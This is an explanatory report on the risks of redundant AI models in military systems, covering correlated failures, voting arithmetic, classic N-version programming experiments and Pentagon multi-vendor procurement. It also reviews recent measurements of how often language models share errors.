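# Running several AI models together in safety-critical military systems: the risks, and how redundancy is tested

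## What does it mean to run several AI models together in a military system?

A military system runs several AI models together when two or more trained models contribute to the same task. For example, a drone-detection post at an airfield might use three. Two image models from different companies process video from one camera aimed at the approach, and each labels moving objects as drones, birds or aircraft. The third model, a radar classifier, assigns the same labels based on the strength and motion of the radar echo. One operator sees all three models' labels on a screen and decides whether to sound the alarm, jam the object's radio link or ask for permission to shoot it down.

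Engineers call such a system safety-critical because its failure can kill or injure people. If the models miss a drone, it may reach the fuel store, and if they label a crewed helicopter as a drone, the operator may fire on it. Adding another model can make one of these accidents less likely and the other more likely.

The post has redundancy, which means that more than one component can do the same job, so the system need not fail when one component does. It also has some diversity, which means that its builders made the redundant components differently so that they fail on different inputs. Fog spoils the picture for both image models but barely affects the radar. A gull may return an echo much like a small drone's but still look like a gull on camera. The diversity between the two image models is harder to judge. Different companies made them, but the companies may have trained them on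 much the same photographs of popular quadcopters, and both models depend on one camera.

A shared failure, which engineers also call a common-mode or correlated failure, occurs when two or more models are wrong on the same input. Suppose two image models are classifying a fixed-wing drone of unfamiliar shape. If one labels it a bird and the other an aircraft, both are wrong, but the mismatch gives the operator a reason to look again. If both label it a bird, they have made an identical error, which is a shared failure where the models give the same wrong answer. A vote between them would accept that answer.

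The joint failure rate is the share of inputs on which all the models being compared are wrong. Multiplying the models' individual failure rates gives the joint rate only if their failures are independent, meaning that one model's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. If two models are each wrong on 5% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.25% of inputs. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, both will be wrong on 5%, and the second model adds no protection against error.

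### Five arrangements

An engineer can connect the airfield's models in several ways, and the choice determines which failures an extra model can help with.

In **parallel voting**, each model processes the scene separately, and a voting rule combines their outputs into one. Under a 2-out-of-3 rule, any two matching outputs decide the result, so if the radar classifier and one image model both output "drone", the alarm sounds whatever the third model outputs. A rule that sounds the alarm on any single detection misses fewer drones but causes more false alarms, and a rule that requires all three models to agree has the opposite effect. The more often the models fail together, the less safety the extra votes add.

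**A main model with a monitor** uses one image model to produce the output and a separate component, the monitor, to check it. The monitor can block the output or switch to a fallback. It can be much simpler than the model. For example, a rule could reject the label "quadcopter" for anything flying at 250 metres a second. Such a rule needs no training data, and much of its value comes from having almost nothing in common with a neural network. A designer could also use a second large model as the monitor. This might catch subtler mistakes, but the second model might have the same blind spots as the one it checks.

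A **standby model** is a second image model that sits idle until the first one stops, then takes over. Knowing when to switch is difficult. Simple software can detect a crash because the model's output stops. But a model that keeps producing confident wrong labels appears to be working, so the standby never starts unless a monitor also checks for bad output.

In a **chain**, each model works from the previous model's output. For example, one image model finds a moving object and cuts it out of the frame, a second identifies the object's type from the cut-out, and a language model turns the result into a written alert. This system has three models but no redundancy, because none of them can do another's job. If the first model cuts out the wrong patch of sky, the second may label a cloud as a drone, and the operator then receives a fluent but false alert. This is a cascade, a series of failures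 in which one component's error becomes the next component's input.

**A person can compare the models' answers.** This was the original arrangement at the airfield post, with three labels on one screen. The operator acts as the voting rule and may have information the models lack, such as a phone call about a friendly helicopter due in ten minutes. But operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgement. Three matching labels will probably persuade a tired operator more than one would, even if all three are the same mistake.

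Real systems can combine these arrangements. In a chain, for example, several models might vote at one step while another step has a standby model, so a buyer can learn very little about a system's safety from the number of models alone.

### Keeping the service running, and catching wrong answers

People want a second model for two different reasons, which they often confuse. One is availability, so that the service continues if a supplier goes bankrupt, cancels the contract or has an outage. The other is correctness, so that someone or something notices when an answer is wrong.

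At the airfield, availability is easy to distinguish from protection against errors. If the maker of the main image model withdraws it overnight and the crew switches to the other one, the post keeps working, but the switch doesn't help with a gull that both models label a drone. If both models instead run all day and the alarm sounds only when they agree, the crew gains some protection against false alarms but loses some availability, because losing either model silences the alarm.

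Availability and correctness also require different evidence. For availability, the buyer has to show that the substitute does the job to an acceptable standard and measure how long the switch takes. For correctness, testers have to run the models on the same inputs, count the joint failures, and show that something useful happens when the outputs differ. A contract with a second supplier provides none of this evidence. The word "diversity" adds to the confusion because procurement officials use it to mean having several companies to buy from, while engineers use it to mean having components that fail on different inputs. Models from two companies can still fail on the same inputs.

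### What the Pentagon has bought

The United States has published more than other countries about its use of several suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each contract was worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out several steps of a task on its own. The office was also giving staff access to models inside existing platforms, including the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform built by the data company Palantir.

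On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling details. The department gave no date for the models' arrival. Anthropic is not on the list because the department designated it a supply chain risk after it insisted on contractual limits on the use of its models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic won the dispute in one federal court in August, lost in another in September and has challenged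 the loss.

Roslyn Layton, a technology policy researcher, sorted the eight companies by the layer each supplies in a commentary for Federal News Network: SpaceX for connectivity, OpenAI and Google for frontier models, NVIDIA for computing hardware, Reflection for open-weight models (models whose trained parameters the customer can hold and inspect), and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon for deployment at scale. If she is right, only a few of the eight supply models that could stand in for one another. A firm that hosts other firms' models does not provide a backup for them, and an outage at that firm could take down several models at once.

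For unclassified use, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) opened a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined it on 31 August 2026. In its release on the May agreements, the department said the portal had more than 1.3 million users after five months.

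President Trump turned the preference for several suppliers into policy in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He accused earlier administrations of having "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and gave the Secretary of War and the heads of the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. He also ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary could disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Most of these measures concern availability, but the ban on unapproved changes also concerns correctness, since an update made after testing can change which inputs a model gets wrong.

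In the same memorandum, Trump separately requires AI systems to be reliable and robust. He defines reliable as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robust means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. The memorandum does not direct agencies to meet these requirements by using the several vendors' models to check one another.

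### Why officials want more than one model

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, has given the fullest explanation. Breaking Defense reported that when the department announced the May agreements, he called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and said he had wanted "diversity of supply". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted him as saying in September that relying on one model alone had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. He argued that the lead changes every month, perhaps every week. He added that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both, so each had its own attributes "depending on the mission".

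Control over the terms of use is another motive. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites Michael's view that one company cannot control the US military's rules. Cameron Stanley, the War Department's AI chief, made the commercial argument to CNBC: "Overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing" (Business Today, *US military expands Google AI partnership for classified work*). In its release, the department also mentioned long-term flexibility and preventing "vendor lock", in which a customer cannot afford to leave a supplier.

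These are sensible reasons for a large buyer, but none of them is that a second model would catch the first one's mistakes. If anything, Michael's remark about speed and preference suggests picking one model for each mission, and a model cannot catch an error on an input it is not run on.

The idea of comparing models came from outside the department. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, argued in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that access to multiple models helps users learn, because they can "directly compare responses, accuracy and speed". This is the arrangement in which a person compares the answers. Kahn offered it as a way to teach people that AI systems differ, not as a safeguard for targeting or any other safety-critical task. She said in the same interview that users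 would need training against automation bias.

Some users would find it hard to do more than put the same question to several chatbots and read the answers. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API, the interface through which one program can call another. Without an API, staff cannot connect the portal's chatbots to their own voting rule or monitor.

### Reported use in operations

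The best-documented operational case is the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A source familiar with the model's military use described a smaller role to CBS News, saying that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that people still drove the targeting. The two accounts may describe the same work, since a summary that brings certain sites to an analyst's attention affects which ones reach the target list. Public sources do not establish how large a role Claude played.

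Maven itself is a data-fusion and decision-support program. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior officials, it had helped to identify priority targets and choose the weapons for them. The platform's reported functions suggest that a language model works on the program's output and passes a summary to a planner, which would form a chain, but nobody has published a diagram of which component feeds which. If this is right, errors could travel along the chain even if many suppliers were ready to replace the language model.

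A second supplier's model may have been used in the same campaign. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said Grok also had a role. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's later statement that the Pentagon had depended on a single model, unless he meant only certain networks or tasks. Even if the claim is true, it would show only that two models were used in the same war, not that they worked on the same question.

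Neither the department's releases, nor NSPM-11, nor the press accounts of the Iran campaign describe AI models voting on a safety-critical decision, or one supplier's model checking another's. Such arrangements may exist in classified programmes, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted in May that it was unclear how the department would use its new tools. For now, the contracts are the only public basis for arguing that the American multi-vendor policy makes military AI less prone to error.

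The record on availability is better, though mixed. Replacing Claude was an unplanned test of how fast the department could change models. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". Toh and Mullins, writing in late October, still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Michael has the better view of the migration, but he also has an interest in its success, and his figure measures how much work has moved, not how well the new models do it. The change also took months, which is too slow for a standby model in the engineering sense, since that has to take over while the drone is still in the air.

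The department has meanwhile been consolidating the systems that underlie the models. All US combatant commands use Maven for intelligence and operations data, and the department's AI chief says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A commander whose Maven connection fails loses access to every model inside it, whoever made them. Even three excellent models will share a failure if Maven gives them the same wrong coordinates, and changing suppliers won't fix it.

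More suppliers also mean more work in test and evaluation, the trials and analysis the military uses to judge a system before and after it enters service. Kane and Chaudhry object that the department went from one frontier vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in staff, infrastructure or legal capacity for evaluation. Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing the department's models, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that it is not due until June 2027. Their concern is with testing the models one by one, and measuring how often any two fail together takes further trials on the same inputs.

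### Britain, NATO and China

Comparable public accounts for British forces or NATO are hard to find. The British defence think tank RUSI has examined AI in targeting, but its *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* discusses the American use of Claude in Maven, so it is evidence of British interest more than of British practice. The paper warns that staff may sacrifice human consideration for speed as AI tools become normal in both office and operational systems, and this warning applies to any armed force.

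In a Federal News Network commentary arguing for American open-weight models, Layton lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu AI and infrastructure linked to Huawei as parts of a Chinese military ecosystem that uses AI for surveillance, target recognition, war-gaming and command and control. She does not describe particular systems, but her list suggests that the Chinese military, too, can draw on several suppliers. It is not publicly known whether the military runs their models on the same task, or what happens when two of them disagree.

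## How much safety should a second or third model add?

If an armed force ran several suppliers' models on the same task and let them vote, it would be easy to calculate how much safer the vote was than one model, provided the models failed independently. They rarely do, and most research on the question examines how far real systems fall short of independence. Nearly all of that research concerns conventional software written for reactors, aircraft or university experiments, so applying it to military AI is an inference.

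### A vote between independent models

Say that each of the three models at the airfield post gives a wrong label to a share p of the objects it processes. A 2-out-of-3 vote fails when at least two models are wrong. There are three ways for exactly two to be wrong, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to be wrong, with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

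3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If three models fail independently and each is wrong 5% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 0.725% of the time, about a seventh as often. With five models, the figure drops to about 0.12%. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calls claims that adding components can achieve any level of safety "largely mathematical curiosities", because components rarely if ever fail with complete independence.

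The formula counts every case of two wrong models as a failed vote, even if their labels differ and the mismatch alerts the operator. But if the models only classify objects as "drone" or "not drone", two wrong models always give the same answer.

Voting also helps only when each model is right more than half the time. If three models are each wrong on 60% of some class of objects, a majority vote among them is wrong on about 65%.

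Other voting rules give different failure rates. If the alarm sounds when either of two image models reports a drone, the post misses a drone only when both models miss it. If each model misses 5% of drones and their errors are independent, this happens for 0.25% of drones. But if each model also mistakes 5% of birds for drones, the same rule gives a false alarm for 9.75% of birds. How much the second model reduces missed drones depends on how far the joint failure rate rises above 0.25%.

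### Inputs that are hard for every model

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why we should expect programs written by separate teams to fail together. It starts from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Its model assigns each input x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the probability that a program picked at random from all those developers might have written will fail on x. The average of θ over the inputs that arise in use is the failure rate of a typical program.

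Now pick two versions independently. On any particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the average of θ², which always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if the models failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the joint failure rate will exceed the product of the individual rates.

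Suppose three models are each wrong 5% of the time, as before, but their errors are concentrated on the same kinds of object. On 90% of objects, such as ordinary quadcopters in clear weather, each model is wrong 1% of the time. On the other 10%, perhaps unfamiliar shapes at dusk, each is wrong 41% of the time. The average is still 5% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%). If the models err independently within each group, any two are both wrong on 0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (41%)² = 1.69% of objects, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across all objects.

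The reason is that one model's failure is evidence that the input is hard. In the example, 82% of a model's errors occur on hard objects, so once the first model has failed, the second model's chance of failing rises from 5% to about 34%. This happens even if the models were developed separately and neither influences the other.

The vote does worse still. At least two of the three models are wrong on about 0.03% of easy objects, but on 36.6% of hard ones, hardly better than the 41% for a single model. Overall, the 2-out-of-3 vote fails on about 3.7% of objects, compared with 5% for a single model and the 0.725% that the independence formula predicts. Using five models would lower the error rate only to about 3.35%.

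The gap can be much wider when failures are rare. In an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs, Littlewood and colleagues calculate an average failure probability of 0.0058 for one program and 0.0037 for a pair. An engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would have multiplied 0.0058 by itself to get about 0.00003, understating the pair's failure probability by a factor of about 110.

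When Eckhardt and Lee's model is applied to neural networks, a "version" is a trained network, drawn from all those that developers might have trained for the job. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the draws are independent, which for conventional programs means that the teams writing them don't influence each other. Two AI models trained on the same photographs aren't independent draws, and they may fail together even more often than the formula predicts. How often current models do so has to be measured.

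The formula also depends on the mix of inputs, which the enemy partly controls in war. If an attacker learns which drones are hard for the models and sends more of them, hard objects might make up 30% of the total instead of 10%. Each model's error rate would then rise from 5% to 13%, and the vote's error rate would rise from 3.7% to 11%. Three models would give very little more protection than one, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

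### Models that find different inputs hard

Shared difficulty isn't inevitable. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so an input may be hard for programs built by method A and easy for those built by method B. The joint failure rate then becomes

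joint failure rate = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which is impossible when both versions come from the same method.

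At the airfield, the two methods might be an image model and a radar classifier. Suppose each is wrong 41% of the time on the 10% of objects that are hard for it, and 1% of the time on the rest. Objects in fog are hard for the image model, gulls are hard for the radar classifier, and for simplicity no object is hard for both. Both are then wrong on only 0.09% of objects, about a third of the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. The joint rate would be exactly 0.25% if their hard objects overlapped only by chance, and 1.69% again if they overlapped completely.

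Models that each have a 5% error rate can therefore have joint error rates that differ by a factor of almost 19. A buyer who knows only each model's accuracy can't tell which of these systems is on offer. The joint rate depends on whether the inputs that are hard for one model are also hard for the others, and designers have several ways to reduce that overlap.

### The beta factor

Engineers who assess safety equipment often use something simpler. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the redundant units at once, such as a flood or a bad batch of parts. The rest are independent. For two units that each fail with probability p,

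joint failure rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term usually dominates. With p = 5% and β = 10%, the joint rate is about 0.7%, of which 0.5 percentage points come from shared causes. The model is convenient because an assessor has to estimate only one extra number, β, but values that suit pumps or pressure sensors have no obvious bearing on neural networks. Matching the 1.69% in the example with shared hard objects would require a β of about 31%, well above the few per cent that engineers commonly use for redundant hardware.

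A β that is correct for a pair of AI models can give the wrong failure rate for three. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes all the units fail together. With β at 31%, it predicts that a 2-out-of-3 vote will fail about 1.9% of the time, roughly half the true figure of 3.7%. The prediction is too low because a hard object may cause only two of the three AI models to fail, and different objects may defeat different pairs. The vote fails in each of these cases, but the beta-factor model leaves most of them out.

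The table gives the results for models that are all wrong 5% of the time.

| How the failures are related | Two models both wrong | 2-out-of-3 vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each model has its own hard objects | 0.09% | 0.27% |
| Independent failures | 0.25% | 0.725% |
| Beta factor of 31% | 1.69% | 1.9% |
| All models share the same hard objects | 1.69% | 3.7% |
| Models always fail on the same objects | 5% | 5% |

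### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence problem

Theory predicts that separately written programs will fail together. The classic test of this prediction is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. Its advocates had argued that voting could make a system highly reliable even if the individual programs were fairly ordinary, and some analysts had assumed that the programs would fail independently.

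Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. The task was a simplified missile defence problem, originally from an aerospace company. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor. After a version passed 200 random acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on the same million random inputs as the others and compared its results with those of a reference program. They counted a failure on an input if any of the version's 241 results differed from the reference.

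Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that there would have been only about 126 joint failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

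Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another did. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry, not the specification. Programs written on opposite sides of the country also shared failures, and one from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times.

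Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also argued that UCLA's own experiments had produced different results and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity.

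The reply is convincing about the quality of the programs. The average version failed on about 0.07% of inputs, far less often than versions in the earlier UCLA experiments with published figures, although Knight and Leveson admit that at least one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult test cases. They also point out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults in the code without testing statistically whether failures coincided. Programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults can miss shared failures. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since gathered the same kind of data and reached the same conclusion.

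The evidence on testing is suggestive but not decisive. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Their explanation is that test designers may overlook the same awkward cases as the programmers. If this applies to AI, the hard inputs on which two models both fail could also be missing from the test set.

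Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, objected that the experiment counted a system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. The experimenters replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, and that voting on each result separately gave the same figures anyway. This reply is right for a missile interceptor that has seconds to launch, but a mismatch is still useful where an operator can pause and look again, so identical errors are worth counting separately.

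Knight and Leveson's data contain a large gain from redundancy, so their experiment does not show that redundancy is useless. They limited their conclusion to the one application they tested, and wrote that N-version programming might still achieve the required reliability.

### Does imperfect diversity still pay?

In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used the Knight and Leveson data to calculate the average failure rate across all possible groups of three programs under a 2-out-of-3 vote. A single program failed about 700 times per million inputs and a group of three about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. The individual failure rates imply that a group would have failed about once per million inputs if the programs had failed independently. Voting can therefore be well worth using even when it falls far short of the improvement that independence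 would give.

The software engineer Les Hatton based an economic argument on this in 1997. As Littlewood and colleagues describe it, he accepted that versions fail together but thought that three versions of ordinary quality would still be more reliable than one version that had received all the money and effort. He also expected the advantage to grow as the required reliability rose. The argument is appealing for a military buyer, who can choose from several good models already on sale instead of paying to develop each from scratch.

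Littlewood and colleagues objected that the gain isn't a constant that a buyer can rely on. They removed the worst programs from the Knight and Leveson set one at a time, to imitate a better development process. Removing the worst one cut the gain from 19-fold to 11-fold, because part of the vote's success had come from outvoting a single bad program. The gain was down to 7-fold with four programs removed and up to 92-fold with fifteen removed, though by then there were too few failures for the figure to mean much. In a later NASA experiment, testers ran 20 programs under six sets of simulated sensor conditions, and the gain ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold. It was lowest in the condition where the individual programs were most reliable, which is the opposite of what Hatton expected. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, as Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge, but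 the spread alone is a good reason not to promise a buyer any particular figure.

An average also doesn't show how unreliable the worst combinations are. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. An airfield buys one particular set of models, which could be less reliable than the average set.

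The TIGARS project, a British and Japanese collaboration, studied how to show that self-driving vehicles are safe. In a paper from the project, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) draw on the Knight and Leveson data and on a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. They conclude that diversity makes failure 10 to 100 times less likely on average. They advise designers to use diversity, but not to assume that failures are independent.

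These figures come from conventional programs that rarely fail, and a smaller gain should be expected from AI models that are each wrong 5% of the time. Even if the models fail independently, two of them fail together only 20 times less often than one fails alone, and a 2-out-of-3 vote reduces errors by a factor of about 7. A hundredfold gain would require the inputs that are hard for one model to be almost always easy for the others. In the example with shared hard objects, the vote reduces errors by a factor of about 1.4.

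Retraining can also change the gain. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise attacks in records of network traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of about 170,000 test sessions that it had previously got right. If a partner model was also wrong on some of those sessions, the update would have created new shared failures even though overall accuracy improved. The researchers warn that this could happen with a camera model that had been compensating for a weakness in a vehicle's laser sensor, but they hadn't studied whether it happens in practice.

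This matters most when someone wants to claim very high reliability. If two components each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing the one-in-a-thousand figure directly, with 99% confidence, takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. By the same arithmetic, showing one in a million takes about 4.6 million. Testing each component separately and multiplying the failure rates would take far fewer trials, but it requires assuming independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that assumption at such extreme levels of reliability either. Independence is therefore about as hard to establish as the one-in-a-million figure itself.

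### Programs written by AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents in place of the students. A coding agent is a system in which a language model writes, runs and corrects software. The researchers combined five agent products with 23 models from several developers, gave every combination the same missile-defence specification, and asked for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 produced no program or one that crashed.

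On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio is lower than the tenfold one among the students, but it shows little about how many programs failed together on each input, because it counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty.

The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on nearly the same 419 inputs, so any group of three that includes two of those programs fails there too. The failures occurred across programming languages and agent products. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much bigger when the points form a long, thin triangle.

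Voting still reduced failures. Groups of three programs averaged 131 failures per million across all 17,296 possible combinations, compared with 387 for a single program, and 68% of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

That reading is a little generous because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the other 47 average about 173 failures. Much of the threefold gain therefore comes from outvoting one program, which a longer acceptance test would probably have caught. Although 68% of the groups never failed, 56% of the single programs never failed either.

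The two experiments can be compared only roughly, because they used different random inputs and reference programs. The agents' average program failed about half as often as the students' average program. But the agents' average group of three programs failed about three and a half times as often as the students', because so many of the agents had made the same mistake.

The study also differs from the airfield case. Its agents wrote ordinary programs, and those programs voted, not the models themselves. The task was geometry with an exact answer, which is a different kind of task from recognising a drone in video. But the experiment does show that changing the developer, the agent and the programming language doesn't necessarily change where the programs go wrong, and a multi-vendor contract mainly changes the developer.

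### Two accidents with redundant units

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The official inquiry board traced the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran continuously as a standby. Both had the same hardware and software.

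The software came from the smaller Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the system before launch and served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a related value became too large for the 16-bit number the program tried to store it in. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit hit the same error within a fraction of a second and shut down too, so the main computer had no backup to switch to. The computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic forces.

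The board found that the designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a second identical unit helps with because two units rarely break at the same time. The second unit gave no protection against a design fault. In the beta-factor model, β was 100% for this kind of failure. The same would be true of an airfield post that ran two copies of one image model.

The second accident was the crash of a B-2 bomber, the *Spirit of Kansas*, during takeoff from Andersen Air Force Base on Guam on 23 February 2008. It did not involve the kind of software error behind the first. Both pilots ejected, and the US Air Force lost an aircraft worth about $1.4 billion. A B-2's flight computers calculate airspeed and the angle of the oncoming air from 24 pressure sensors. The Air Force's accident investigation board found that moisture had got into three of them before a routine calibration. The calibration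 used their false readings as its baseline, which introduced errors into the air data.

During take-off the computers therefore used the wrong airspeed and calculated that the nose was pointing below the airflow. They pitched it up by about 30 degrees without a command from the pilots, and the aircraft stalled. Redundant sensors make it easy to spot one unit that drifts from the others, but here damp air and a single calibration had corrupted several together, much as one fogged camera would give both image models at the airfield a bad picture.

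Some B-2 crews had learned on an earlier deployment to Guam that switching on the sensor heaters before calibration would evaporate the moisture. The Air Force had not made this a formal procedure, and the crew of the *Spirit of Kansas* did not know about it.

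## How often do current AI models fail together?

Two image models from different companies can make the same mistake even when the airfield's camera gives a clear picture. Most researchers who have counted such shared failures since 2025 tested language models on exam questions, which are cheap to run and easy to mark. There is less evidence on image recognition and very little on radar or infrared, and none of the studies below tested a military system in service.

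### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for each pair of models, how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. It used published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models on a fixed set of questions. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had those of 71 models to 14,042 questions.

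When both models in a pair answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% of the time on HELM. Picking wrong options at random would have given 12.7% and 33%. The most striking pair was a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A buyer who chose them because they had different makers would have gained almost no protection from comparing their answers.

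These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. At 60%, comparing the models' answers would expose only 40% of the cases in which both are wrong. The percentages don't measure how often both are wrong.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. Even after allowing for these factors, the researchers' estimates imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers more often, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM.

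Better models can make fewer identical errors than weaker ones even if they agree more often when both are wrong, so that higher agreement isn't by itself a reason to buy weaker models. Suppose two weaker models are both wrong on 10% of inputs and give the same wrong answer in 42% of those cases. They make identical errors on 4.2% of inputs. If two better models are both wrong on 3% of inputs and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they make identical errors on 1.8% of inputs.

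Some of the models' agreement on wrong answers comes from how exams are written. A good examiner includes a tempting wrong option, so the baseline, which assumes models pick wrong answers at random, is probably too low. A mistake in the answer key would also make every capable model look wrong in the same way. But models also err together outside exams. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the correlation between their departures from human ratings was about 0.65.

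Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers, as a language model might do when acting as a monitor. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Agreement between pairs of models can't show how well a larger group could do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the joint failure rate of a pool of models, which is the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. The pool had 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

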